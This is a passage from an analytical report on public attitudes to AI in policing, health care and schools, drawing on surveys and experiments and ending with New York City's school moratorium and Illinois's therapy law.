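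Many people who objected to live facial recognition in general accepted it for serious crimes. Of the 306 respondents who said the police should never use it to find suspects, 54% accepted it for murder and 52% for terrorism when asked about particular crimes. Only 30% still rejected it for every offence. Their first answer seems to come more from a general dislike of cameras, which a serious enough purpose can overcome, than from a fixed principle.

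Support for facial recognition also rose with trust in the police, from 30% among people who didn't trust them at all to 81% among those who trusted them completely. But even in the least trusting group, only 39% opposed it, so many were undecided. White respondents were more likely than others to support the technology, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found the same divide.

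In the Ipsos poll conducted with the Daily Mail in February 2026, 54% of people said they would feel safer if the camera vans came to their local high street, 13% said they would feel less safe and 29% expected no difference. In the Home Office survey, only 23% chose feeling personally safer from a list of benefits that also included catching criminals (75%) and finding vulnerable or missing people (71%). Many people may feel safer with the vans around without seeing that as the main point of them.

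Ipsos also found that 53% of respondents would accept a loss of privacy in public places if it helped the police catch more criminals, while 24% thought that protecting ordinary citizens' privacy mattered more. This trade-off depends on the cameras working, and 17% did not believe that facial recognition would help to reduce crime.

In the Ipsos survey, 52% of respondents had heard a great deal or a fair amount about police facial recognition, compared with 25% in the Home Office survey 13 months earlier. Some of the increase may come from differences between the two samples.

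### Which agency runs the tool, and whom it watches

All these British figures come from questions about "the police", which leaves open whether people would react differently to another operator. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, tested this with a vignette experiment on 4,198 American adults between November 2021 and January 2022. Each participant read one of eight descriptions of an AI tool, which varied in three ways:

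- The operator was either the participant's local sheriff's office or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the national police agency.
- The tool either predicted where crime was likely, so that the agency could send officers there, or reviewed cases to detect misconduct by officers.
- Half of the descriptions added that the agency did not yet have the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

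Participants then used five-point scales to rate their support for the tool, their trust in the agency to use it responsibly, and their willingness to pay more tax for it and to share their own data.

The operator mattered most. Trust was 0.27 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Willingness to pay tax was 0.14 points higher and willingness to share data was 0.12 higher. Support for the plan itself was only 0.07 points higher, which could be chance. It averaged 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly below the midpoint, perhaps because every description mentioned critics' fears of errors and lost privacy.

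Schiff and colleagues attribute the difference to closeness, since a local officer knows the community, but politics explains at least part of it. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Most American sheriffs identify as Republicans, so many participants may have preferred the agency they saw as on their side. Similarly, the Police Foundation's London poll found that trust in the Metropolitan Police depended far more on politics than on ethnicity.

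On average, participants responded almost the same way to AI that monitors the public and AI that monitors officers, though Schiff and colleagues had expected them to prefer the latter. Republicans leaned towards crime prediction and Democrats towards monitoring officers, and these preferences roughly cancelled out. Compared with other participants, Black participants were somewhat less supportive of crime prediction relative to monitoring officers, but they showed no clear difference in trust or in willingness to pay or share data. The crime-prediction tool identified places, so participants may not have imagined being singled out themselves. An AI that named individuals as likely criminals might have produced a different result.

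Participants responded to who the operator was but not to the warning that the agency lacked expertise. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that public opinion will stop badly prepared police forces from using AI. However, participants answered before ChatGPT existed, and none of the tools were ones that people use directly.

### The same chat with a human or a chatbot

In the Ipsos poll, 57% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with a police chatbot. Chatbots would make the service the public gets from the police worse according to 46%, including 22% who expected it to get a lot worse, while 28% thought it would get better. Expecting worse service can't be the whole reason for the discomfort, because even if everyone who expected it was uncomfortable, another 11% of respondents were uncomfortable without expecting it.

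A poll can't show how much of this reaction is to the chatbot's being a machine, because respondents probably imagine a worse conversation as well. Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025), in *'To whom am I speaking?'*, held the conversation constant. In September 2023 they recruited 640 people in the UK through Prolific, an online panel, and took them through these steps:

1. Participants read about Jane, who comes home to find either graffiti on her property or a burglary. The story made clear that the burglary upset her more.
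2. They read a live chat in which Jane reports the crime to the police. Half saw her talking to "Robin", a human operator, and half to "Bobbybot", an AI. The words were identical, and so was a five-minute wait.
3. They rated how fairly the police had treated Jane, for example whether the police had listened to her and shown her respect. Criminologists call this *procedural justice*, meaning the fairness of the process as opposed to its result.
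4. They read how the chat ended. Either the police promised to send an officer as soon as possible, or they only recorded the report.
5. They rated the fairness of the outcome, how clearly the police had explained it and how satisfied they would have been in Jane's place.

Participants rated the human operator's treatment of Jane as fairer than the chatbot's by 0.32 standard deviations, although both used the same words. A typical reader of the human version gave a higher fairness rating than about 63% of those who read the chatbot version. Participants also found the human's explanation clearer and were more likely to think the decision was based on facts. The researchers had predicted that people would see the machine as more neutral, but they saw the human that way.

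The type of crime had a larger effect, with participants rating the process 0.42 standard deviations fairer for graffiti than for burglary. But the preference for a human was not significantly stronger for burglary, the more serious crime. This matches the American finding that patients were about as willing to choose an AI clinic for possible leukaemia as for sleep apnoea. The human's advantage was 0.39 for burglary and 0.25 for graffiti, as one would expect if stakes mattered, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. Bradford and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects of about 0.5.

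The response that Jane got mattered too, as the ratings of outcome fairness show. They are in standard deviations, with zero as the average.

| Crime and police response | Human operator | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti, officer sent | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Graffiti, report only recorded | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Burglary, officer sent | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Burglary, report only recorded | −0.37 | −0.65 |

(The paper prints −0.04 for the chatbot that only records the graffiti, but its coefficients and confidence interval imply +0.04.)

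For a burglary, a chatbot that sent an officer scored 0.4 higher than a human who only took down the details. People who report a break-in seem to care more about whether somebody comes than about who arranges it. For graffiti, where few people expect a patrol car, a human who only recorded the report scored slightly higher than a chatbot that sent an officer. The odds of a higher overall satisfaction rating were about 1.7 times as great with a human operator rather than a chatbot, and 4.3 times as great when the police sent someone.

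The ratings of Jane's treatment measure the effect of direct contact better than the later ratings do, because participants gave them before they knew what the police would do. The later ratings mix the effect of contact with the effect of autonomy, because participants who read the chatbot version could reasonably assume that Bobbybot had decided whether to send an officer.

The true effect may be smaller than 0.32. In the human version, 65 of the 320 participants thought that Jane was talking to a machine, and the researchers left them out. Nobody mistook the machine for a human. If those 65 found the chat robotic, they would probably have rated it lower, so leaving them out would have raised the human operator's ratings. The name "Bobbybot" may also have sounded like a joke to someone reading about a burglary, and a five-minute wait is normal for a busy person but odd for a computer. But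 participants were judging Jane's experience, and someone whose own home had just been burgled might care more about reaching a human.

A rough calculation helps to compare this result with the CENTRIC consultation. Suppose that people's opinions of a use of AI follow a bell curve, and that they accept the use if their opinion is above some threshold. The drop in acceptance from 62.4% to 27.4% then corresponds to a shift of

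$$\Phi^{-1}(0.624) - \Phi^{-1}(0.274) \approx 0.32 + 0.60 = 0.92$$

standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of people into a position on the curve. Replacing a human with a chatbot lowered the ratings of Jane's treatment by 0.32, about a third of that. Fairness and acceptance are different measures, so the fraction is only a guide. Still, it suggests that dislike of talking to a machine is real but leaves most of the gap between catching child abusers and answering 999 calls to other causes, such as the purpose and the autonomous decision.

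### Politeness from a machine

If people feel that a chatbot treats them less fairly, the police could try making it more courteous. The same team tested this in an experiment with 648 people. *What do the public expect from online crime reporting?* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2024) summarises it alongside the first. Everyone read about a burglary. The operator was again a human or a chatbot, and treated Jane either politely and respectfully or less so.

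Politeness and respect significantly influenced participants' satisfaction when the operator was human, but made little or no difference when it was a chatbot, even though participants noticed which chatbots behaved more fairly. The summary does not give the size of these effects. One explanation is that courtesy from a person is a sign that the person cares, while courtesy from a chatbot only shows how somebody designed it. If so, making chatbots more polite would do little to close the gap.

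Bradford and colleagues recommend keeping humans for serious and sensitive cases and using AI for routine ones. Their first experiment supports only part of this. People were more accepting of any kind of online reporting for graffiti than for burglary, but they preferred the human by a similar margin in both cases. The stronger argument for having humans handle burglaries is that a mistake in those cases would harm the victim more.

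The wider research project behind both experiments concluded that people who contact the police need to believe that someone has recognised their reason for doing so, and that police forces should not design humans out of the process (Scottish Institute for Policing Research [SIPR], 2025). A chatbot can acknowledge a report within seconds, but victims may not feel recognised if they suspect that no officer will ever read it.

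### Police lines that already use AI

Some police forces now let the public use AI directly, with a person still available. Hello Rayo's *Hampshire & Thames Valley Police 'recruit' an AI assistant* describes Bobbi, a chatbot used by the two forces in England. Bobbi answers questions using the same guidance as the human call handlers, but people can't use it to report a crime or in place of 999. If it can't answer, or the user asks for a person, it passes the chat to a human operator.

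The British government went further in August 2026, when it announced an AI system for the 101 line in *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*. About four million of the line's 20 million calls a year are meant for other organisations, such as local councils. The caller explains the problem, and the AI matches it to a list of likely reasons. It then tells the caller how it has understood the problem, and the caller accepts or rejects this before the system redirects the call. Doubtful cases go straight to the police, and callers can always ask for a human handler. Fifteen police forces piloted the system, and the 999 system has not changed.

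Strictly, this is direct use without human review, because no official checks the AI's reading of the call. The caller checks it instead, which works well for a complaint about a noisy neighbour but less well when the caller is too frightened or confused to notice a mistake. The arrangement removes much of what people disliked in the surveys, because the AI does not decide whether to send officers and callers can speak to a person instead. Neither CENTRIC nor Ipsos asked about this kind of system, so their figures probably understate how acceptable it would be.

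American police forces are also handing routine calls to AI. In Boulder, Colorado, an AI agent called Ashley, built on technology from the police equipment company Axon, is to answer the non-emergency line so that dispatchers can spend more time on urgent calls, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). In a survey of 740 emergency communications workers reported by the trade site FireRescue1 (2026), respondents thought that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and answering non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. Their list included both indirect use, such as transcription, and direct use, such as answering calls, so they too were sorting tasks by how much could go wrong.

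Callers' choices are a better guide to their preferences than their answers to a pollster. Riverside, California, offers an optional AI service on its 311 line, which handles enquiries about city services, not police matters. TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026) reports that 93% of callers choose a human instead. That is much higher than the 57% who expressed discomfort in the Ipsos poll, but someone can be comfortable with a chatbot and still choose a person when both are available, especially if the wait is short. More callers might choose the AI at two in the morning or after 40 minutes in a queue.

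## Which differences between uses explain acceptance

Police chatbots and AI that answers 999 calls both poll badly. Both make the public deal with a machine and both replace a person, so the police surveys alone can't show which feature people object to. Comparing uses across schools, health care and policing helps, because features that occur together in one field often occur separately in another. An AI translator, for example, speaks to the patient, but the doctor is still in the room.

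### Ten uses and six features

In the table, "not stated" means that the survey question didn't specify a point, so respondents had to guess. The percentages come from different questions about support, comfort, openness and acceptance, so they can be used to separate popular uses from unpopular ones but not to rank uses with similar percentages.

| Use of AI | Who deals with the AI | Who decides | Stakes | Replaces human contact | Can people refuse? | Children or vulnerable people | Public response |
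|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning lessons | Teacher | Teacher | Low | No | No | Children | 59% support (UK) |
| Tutoring pupils | Pupil | AI picks exercises | Low | Not stated | Not stated | Children | 60% support (US) |
| Marking coursework | Teacher | Not stated | High | Perhaps | No | Children | 27% support (UK) |
| Translating for a patient | Patient and doctor | Patient and doctor | High | Sometimes an interpreter | Not stated | Patients | 78% open to it (US) |
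| Deciding insurance claims | Insurer | AI, with or without a reviewer | High | No | No | Patients | 46% want no AI (US) |
| Helping a doctor diagnose | Doctor | Doctor | High | No | Not stated | Patients | 60% uncomfortable (US) |
| Scanning faces from vans | Police | Officer | High | No | Hardly | Any passer-by | 64% support (England and Wales) |
| Answering police enquiries | Enquirer | Nobody: it gives information | Low | Yes | Not stated | Some enquirers | 57% uncomfortable (England and Wales) |
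| Taking 999 calls | Caller | AI | High | Yes | Not stated | Callers in danger | 27.4% accept (UK) |
| Deciding bail and release | Courts and prisons | AI | High | Not stated | No | Prisoners | 29.3% accept (UK) |

Whether people deal directly with the AI fails to explain acceptance for six of the ten uses. Lesson planning, tutoring, translation and the camera vans are popular, although support for lesson planning is lower in the United States, where it fell to 49%. Two of these four involve direct contact, since pupils use the tutor and patients use the translator themselves. Marking coursework, deciding insurance claims, helping a doctor diagnose and deciding bail are all unpopular, even though the public never deals directly with the AI in any of them.

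Who makes the decision explains acceptance better at the bottom of the table. Fewer than 30% accept AI taking 999 calls or granting bail, where it decides something serious by itself. But most Americans are also uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, even though the doctor still makes the diagnosis. The police chatbot is unpopular too, although it decides nothing, and many Americans rejected AI for insurance claims even with human review. People don't always object to autonomous decisions either, as CENTRIC found with the system that orders police uniforms.

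Most of the unpopular uses have high stakes. But people accept translation, where a mistake could lead to the wrong dose, and the vans, where one could lead to a wrongful stop, and the police chatbot was unpopular despite its low stakes. Experiments on stakes have also had mixed results. Robertson and colleagues found that a more serious illness did not make Americans significantly less willing to choose an AI clinic. Juravle and colleagues found in 2020 that people's preference for human doctors over AI grew with the danger of the disease, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes.

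Losing human contact would explain why people dislike a fairly harmless police chatbot. It may also explain the dislike of AI marking, if people assume that the teacher will stop reading the work. It doesn't explain attitudes to AI in insurance claims, which few people discuss face to face. AI used by a doctor is a borderline case. The patient still sees the doctor, but far more Americans expect AI to worsen relations between patients and providers than to improve them.

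Polls reveal little about refusal because the questions rarely mention it. A use can be popular without offering a choice, since passers-by can hardly refuse the vans and pupils can't refuse a lesson plan. Still, choice seems to help. In the 2020 study, telling people that AI was better at diagnosis did not raise their trust in it, but letting them choose between an AI and a human doctor raised it sharply. Participants were also nudged heavily towards the AI, so the choice may not explain the whole increase.

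Children or vulnerable people appear in nearly every row, whether or not the use is popular, so their presence can't explain much of the difference in acceptance. It seems to matter more for the conditions people set, such as a minimum age for pupils' own use.

Combinations of features explain acceptance better than any single feature. Both uses in which AI alone decides something serious are unpopular, and so are both uses that clearly replace a person. But with ten uses and six features, some combination will nearly always fit by chance. The table also leaves out trust in the operator, which differs between insurers and doctors, and the purpose of the use, which probably explains much of the support for the vans.

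### Eight uses put to the same people

Results from separate polls can differ because of the pollsters as well as the uses they ask about. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* avoids this problem by asking the same 3,513 UK residents about eight uses. The institute, a British research organisation, ran the survey in October and November 2024 with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The sample came from a panel that NatCen recruits at random, and 222 people took part by telephone. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, and then weighted the answers to match the population.

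Respondents rated how beneficial each use was and, separately, how much it concerned them. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a *net benefit* score between −3 and +3.

| Use of AI | Direct or indirect use | Does benefit outweigh concern? | Most common specific concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | Indirect | Yes (+1.34) | Overreliance on technology (64%) |
| Facial recognition in policing | Indirect | Yes (+1.17) | Overreliance on technology (57%) |
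| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | Direct | Yes (+0.38) | Weaker problem-solving and critical thinking (66%) |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | Indirect | Yes | Ignoring individual differences (59%) |
| Robotic care assistants | Direct | No (−0.07) | Less human interaction (82%) |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | Indirect | No | Overreliance and ignoring individual differences (60% each) |
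| Mental health chatbots | Direct | No (−0.56) | Less human interaction (68%) |
| Driverless cars | Direct | No | Unreliability (69%) |

At face value, these results support the simple claim, since benefit outweighs concern for three of the four indirect uses but only one of the four direct ones. But the comparison is uneven, because two of the direct uses replace human care and a third could run someone over.

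The two kinds of chatbot are a fairer comparison because people use both directly and can usually leave either conversation when they like. Yet 63% called general chatbots beneficial, while 36% said the same of mental health chatbots. A mental health chatbot takes the place of someone who is supposed to care, and the person using it is more likely to be vulnerable. Views of indirect uses also varied a lot, with 86% seeing benefit in AI for cancer scans and 47% in AI for welfare assessments.

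The most common concern about cancer scans and facial recognition was that professionals would rely on the technology instead of their own judgement. Putting a professional in charge does not remove this concern, because many people doubt that the professional will keep checking the technology. They can have this doubt and still approve of its use. For facial recognition, 91% of people saw it as beneficial and 39% found it concerning, so at least 30% must have thought it was both.

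Most respondents (63%) were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. A procedure for appeals would make 65% more comfortable with AI, and 72% said the same of laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. Only 8% thought that an accurate decision mattered more than an explanation. Concern about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% to 59% over the same period, although the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the two samples differ, so the change is only a rough guide.

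Facial recognition in policing concerned 39% of the public, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. The margin of error for the 198 Black respondents is at least 7 points, much less than their 18-point gap with the public. More than 60% of both groups worried about false accusations, compared with 54% of the public. But 80% of each group called general chatbots beneficial, 17 points above the public. Black and Asian people were therefore more likely than average to see benefit in an AI tool they can use themselves, and more likely to worry about one that the police use on them, which is the opposite of what the simple claim implies.

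People with low incomes saw less net benefit in most uses, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, ethnicity and other traits. They have reason to be wary of automated welfare and loan decisions, but they were also less positive about robotic care assistants, which 48% of them called beneficial, compared with 55% of the public. Only 41% of people with few digital skills saw benefit in general chatbots.

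Acceptance also varies with people's politics, at least for some uses. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, split the same respondents by political outlook. The most right-wing third gave facial recognition a net benefit score of +1.5, and the most left-wing third gave it +0.8. For welfare assessments the scores were +0.2 and −0.6, but for cancer scans they were almost equal, at +1.4 and +1.3. The groups differ most where the state uses AI to police people or decide who gets money, so their answers about AI probably reflect, in part, their opinions of the police or the benefits system.

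### Choosing between uses

In a choice experiment, researchers show people two scenarios with randomly varied features and ask which they prefer. Respondents have to choose, whereas they could approve of every use on a list. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature influences the answer.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government unit, asked 4,225 adults to compare pairs of AI applications in an August 2023 survey. In *Public attitudes to data and AI*, CDEI reports that the application generally mattered more than its risks or benefits. People favoured AI that detects cancer or identifies people who need financial support, and disliked AI that marks homework or assesses whether someone will fail to repay a loan. All four would normally be indirect uses, so direct interaction with the AI can't explain the split. Clear safeguards made people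 less sensitive to the risks, but the application still mattered.

The positive response to using AI to find people who need money is surprising next to the Ada Lovelace Institute's result on welfare eligibility, because both uses involve a computer examining someone's finances. One difference is that identifying need suggests an offer of help, whereas assessing eligibility suggests a possible refusal. The same difference separates cancer detection from loan assessment. Acceptance may depend on whether people think the AI is being used to find a reason to help them or a reason to turn them down, although neither survey tested this directly.

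The government's next survey, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), suggests that the organisation matters as well, although its choice experiment was about sharing personal data, not uses of AI. The organisation receiving the data accounted for 39% of people's preferences, the one sharing it for 33% or 34%, safeguards for 15% and the purpose for only 12%. These shares were nearly the same whether the data was anonymous or identified individuals. People most preferred scenarios involving the National Health Service (NHS) and least preferred those involving big technology companies.

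Purpose seemed to dominate in 2023 and barely count in 2024, but this may reflect how the uses were described. The 2023 applications probably brought an operator to mind, such as the NHS for cancer and a bank for loans. The 2024 purposes, such as measuring "the quality of their work", were vague enough to suit any organisation, so people had little to react to except the organisation's name. The experiment also offered no way to refuse, so someone who disliked both scenarios still had to pick one.

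### Jobs that people think need a person

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, come closest to comparing direct uses with one another. They described possible AI systems to 197 people and asked whether developers should build each one. Half the participants judged five personal health tools, and the other half judged AI in five jobs. The researchers scored yes as 1 and no as −1, so an average score of $m$ means that a share of $(1+m)/2$ said yes.

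The health tools averaged 0.68, meaning 84% said yes, while AI in the five jobs averaged 0.18, or 59%. The AI primary school teacher scored lowest, at −0.24 (38%), followed by the lawyer, at 0.04 (52%). Most of the ten uses would involve dealing directly with the public, including the teacher, the lawyer and a telemarketer, so the difference looks more like a reaction to AI taking over somebody's job than to contact with a machine. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the personal tools were all about health and different people judged the two groups. People also don't object to AI in every job, since 83% said yes to it in IT support.

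Support for the health tools fell as the stakes rose. Mun and colleagues ranked the tools on a five-step scale based on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, and each step up lowered the score by 0.11. Moving from the lowest risk to the highest would therefore cut the share saying yes by about 22 points. Advice on a possible illness, which people would get before seeing a doctor, had the lowest support of the five tools, at 67%.

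The participants also explained their answers in writing. The researchers had a language model sort the explanations, after checking its sorting against 100 explanations that people had sorted. In most explanations, participants weighed costs against benefits, but in 30% of those about the AI teacher they appealed to a rule, the highest share for any use. One participant wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary", an objection that better test results or a lower error rate would not answer.

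Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, offer a psychological explanation of why people fear AI more in some jobs than in others. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People were more afraid when they saw a mismatch between the traits a job requires and the traits AI could have. Someone who thinks a care worker needs warmth, and that a machine can't have any, would fear an AI care worker more than someone who thinks the job is mainly lifting and feeding. Differences between countries also followed from people's beliefs about what a job requires and what AI could have.

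This account fits the popularity of translation, if people think it mainly requires accuracy, and the unpopularity of mental health chatbots. It doesn't assume that people dislike contact with AI in itself. But the study measured fears and beliefs together, and a person who already fears AI judges may be quicker to say that AI could never be fair, so the fear could partly cause the mismatch.

One small study that Biały and colleagues reviewed suggests that people can object to less human involvement even when they would never have met the humans involved. In 2023, researchers asked 172 British people about using AI to help allocate livers for transplant, a system that patients would never deal with themselves. Although 69% accepted this, nearly 62% thought that AI would dehumanise health care, and that belief was the strongest predictor of rejecting this use of AI.

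### How one gap can have two explanations

Only 12.4% of the 251 studies in the review were survey experiments, while nearly 60% relied on surveys. An ordinary survey often compares AI that deals with the public and decides alone to AI used by a professional who checks its work. An example with invented numbers shows how this comparison can mislead.

Suppose that two towns are considering AI for handling requests for help. The invented percentages show how many residents would accept each possible system.

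| | Town A: human review | Town A: autonomous decision | Town B: human review | Town B: autonomous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect use | 70% | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| Direct use | 65% | 35% | 40% | 35% |

In Town A, direct use lowers acceptance by 5 points and removing human review lowers it by 30. In Town B, the effects are reversed. Suppose a pollster asks about only two of the systems, one that staff operate and check (indirect use with human review) and one that residents talk to and that decides alone (direct use with an autonomous decision). The pollster finds 70% acceptance for the first and 35% for the second in both towns, and reports that people are 35 points less willing to accept AI when they have to deal with it themselves. That figure is seven times the actual effect of direct use in Town A.

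The survey measures only the sum of two effects. In Town A,

$$70-35=\underbrace{(70-65)}_{\text{direct use}}+\underbrace{(65-35)}_{\text{no review}}=5+30$$

and in Town B the same 35 points are 30 + 5. No increase in the sample size would help, because the survey never asks about the two systems that tell the towns apart.

The mistake matters when the councils write their rules. Suppose both towns start with the system that residents talk to and that decides alone, which 35% accept. If only staff used it and nobody checked its decisions, acceptance would rise to 40% in Town A and 65% in Town B. If residents still talked to it but someone reviewed each decision, acceptance would rise to 65% in Town A and 40% in Town B. CENTRIC's comparison of using AI to find child abusers with using it to take 999 calls has the same weakness.

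The two effects may not simply add together. If only 20% of people in Town A accepted direct use with an autonomous decision, direct use would lower acceptance by 5 percentage points with human review and by 20 without it. Direct use would then have no single effect to report, and a rule requiring human review would also remove most of the objection to talking to the machine.

### An experiment that could separate the features

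Telling the towns apart requires describing one service and varying each feature independently. Consider a doctor's surgery that uses AI to decide how soon to see patients who send in their symptoms. Each respondent would read one version, with these details chosen at random:

- An AI asks the patient follow-up questions, or a receptionist does so in writing and enters the answers into the AI.
- A nurse checks each recommendation before it takes effect, or nobody does.
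- The symptom is a mild rash or chest pain.
- Someone from the surgery phones the patient to discuss the result, or the patient only gets a message.
- The patient can ask for staff to handle the request without AI, or can't.
- The patient is an adult or an eight-year-old whose parent sends the request.

That makes 64 versions ($2^6$), but the experiment doesn't need a large group for each one. Half of all respondents would read about the AI asking questions and half about the receptionist, and the same people would also divide into halves for every other feature. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two halves, each half needs about

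$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people, where *p* is the typical share who accept the service. For a 5-point difference and *p* = 0.5, this gives about 1,570 people in each half, or 3,140 in total, fewer than took part in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey. Testing whether two features reinforce each other is harder. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take about four times as many people.

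Respondents should also say who they think checked the recommendation and whether a person was still available. If half of those who read about an unchecked system assumed that a nurse would step in, the experiment would underestimate the effect of human review. Repeating it with a school and a police force would show whether the results hold outside medicine.

### What people say and what they do

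Even in a good experiment, people react to an imagined service, and people use AI much more than their answers about it would suggest. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use it every week despite widespread worries about privacy and trust. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, weekly use rose from 18% to 34% in a year.

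A much larger survey also found that use is common. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 UK adults at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. In the previous three months, 59% had used generative AI, and 74% were concerned that AI might give inaccurate information. If both figures are right, at least 33% of adults had recently used generative AI and were worried about its accuracy. About 21% of the adults at those addresses responded, and those who didn't may use AI less.

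Concern barely seems to affect whether people use AI. Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) reports the company's December 2025 poll of 1,427 adults. Overall, 69% used AI tools and 21% used them daily. Among the 38% who were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI, the figures were 68% and 21%. Of all respondents, 72% were worried about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions.

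People seem willing to deal with AI directly when they start the conversation and decide what to do with the result, which makes these answers less contradictory than they look. The most common uses in the Verian poll were finding information (55%) and writing letters, emails or other short messages (29%), where the user can ignore a bad answer. A YouGov survey from the same month found that 72% would not trust AI to act for them without their approval. In Verian's poll, 21% of adults even asked AI for legal, financial or personal advice, and 60% of those were concerned about the accuracy of its answers.

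Use does not prove acceptance either. The consultancy EY found in 2026 that 74% of Britons had used AI recently but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI, according to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*. In the same survey, 35% had used AI for customer support, City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss* reports. Customers rarely choose how a company answers their enquiries, so some of that 35% may have wanted a person and got a chatbot. Some people are also cutting back, and even the heaviest users are ambivalent, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*.

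People's behaviour is most informative when they can choose between a human and an AI, as on the enquiry line in Riverside, California. To learn from callers' choices, a hospital or police force would need to record how long each caller would have had to wait for a human.

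## Rules that treat professional use and public use differently

Legislators and regulators already distinguish in some way between AI that works through a professional and AI that deals with the public. They have not waited for an experiment that separates the effect of contact with AI from the effects of human review and stakes. New York City has a rule for schools, Illinois has one for therapy, and Utah and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have rules for medicine. The European Union's AI Act covers nearly every field.

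### New York City's schools

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on *student-facing* generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14). Student-facing tools include chatbots, tutors and others that respond to a pupil's prompts. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of those in the city's public schools. The city's written guidance, New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, also covers older pupils and staff.

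| Who | Where the city allows AI | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils up to eighth grade | Assistive technology for disabled pupils, and tools that pupils learning English need | All other student-facing generative AI |
| High school pupils | Two 45-minute lessons a year about AI, career courses and five pilot programmes | Companion chatbots and nearly everything else |
| Teachers and other staff | Planning lessons, translating, drafting messages | Grading, monitoring behaviour, deciding on placement or promotion, writing special education plans, counselling pupils in crisis |

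The bottom row has little to do with direct use. The city forbids grading essays with AI even though pupils never deal with the grading software, and most British adults in the YouGov poll also opposed AI marking. So the city's rule for pupils depends on who is using the AI, while its rule for staff depends on whether the AI's output would decide something about a child or replace an adult's care.

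Mayor Zohran Mamdani defended the moratorium by arguing that children need teachers and human connection, and should wrestle with hard problems on their own. His worries are about what AI displaces, not about wrong or harmful answers. They are hard to reconcile with the guidance's defence of the high school pilots. That defence is that a teacher can concentrate on one small group while the other pupils get help that a worksheet couldn't give them, which would be equally true of a class of 12-year-olds.

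The pilots can include at most 50,000 pupils, about 17% of those in high school, and no more than five classes per school. Pupils use Quill, a close-reading tool, for 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a maths coach, for 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework. A trained teacher has to supervise.

Parents had a lot to do with the moratorium. News 12 New York reported that the city's first AI guidelines, in March, barred teachers from sending out an AI translation as the final draft of a critical message. The guidelines did much less to limit pupils' own use, which is what parents were campaigning about. Noel Hidalgo of the civic technology group BetaNYC wrote that parents then organised and forced a change (Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*), though Hidalgo's claim that the guidelines restricted nothing is too strong.

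The rule has been hard to carry out. Officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs but did not publish a list. They named the digital tutor Amira and a reading curriculum from the publisher HMH. An HMH spokesperson replied that the elementary school curriculum had no student-facing AI to turn off, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded there may be more AI in classrooms than the city knows about, because companies add it through updates. The head of the teachers' union objected that teachers would end up policing software themselves (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor quoted by Education Week (2026), thought it might be impossible to switch off generative AI for whole schools.

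The rule works badly for a seven-year-old who practises with the tutor Amira, which 222 city schools were using. A mistake by the tutor would do little harm and a teacher is normally in the room, but the city has told the company to turn off its AI. At home the same child can ask a chatbot anything, and the guidance offers little there beyond a request for parents' help.

Supporters of the pause can fairly answer that nobody has shown such tutors help, and that waiting a year does little harm. But the city has put all five of its pilots in high schools, so those pilots will not show whether a tutor helps a seven-year-old. In April 2027, a coalition of parents, teachers, pupils and experts is due to recommend what happens next.

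New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, but by May the chancellor at the time was ready to embrace it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Los Angeles, which had blocked ChatGPT a month before New York, also returned to a ban in September 2026, and its new ban applies to pupils of every age.

### Therapy in Illinois

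Illinois treats a therapist's paperwork differently from conversation with the client. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act became law and took effect on 1 August 2025. The Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0054*) sorts a therapist's work into three kinds.

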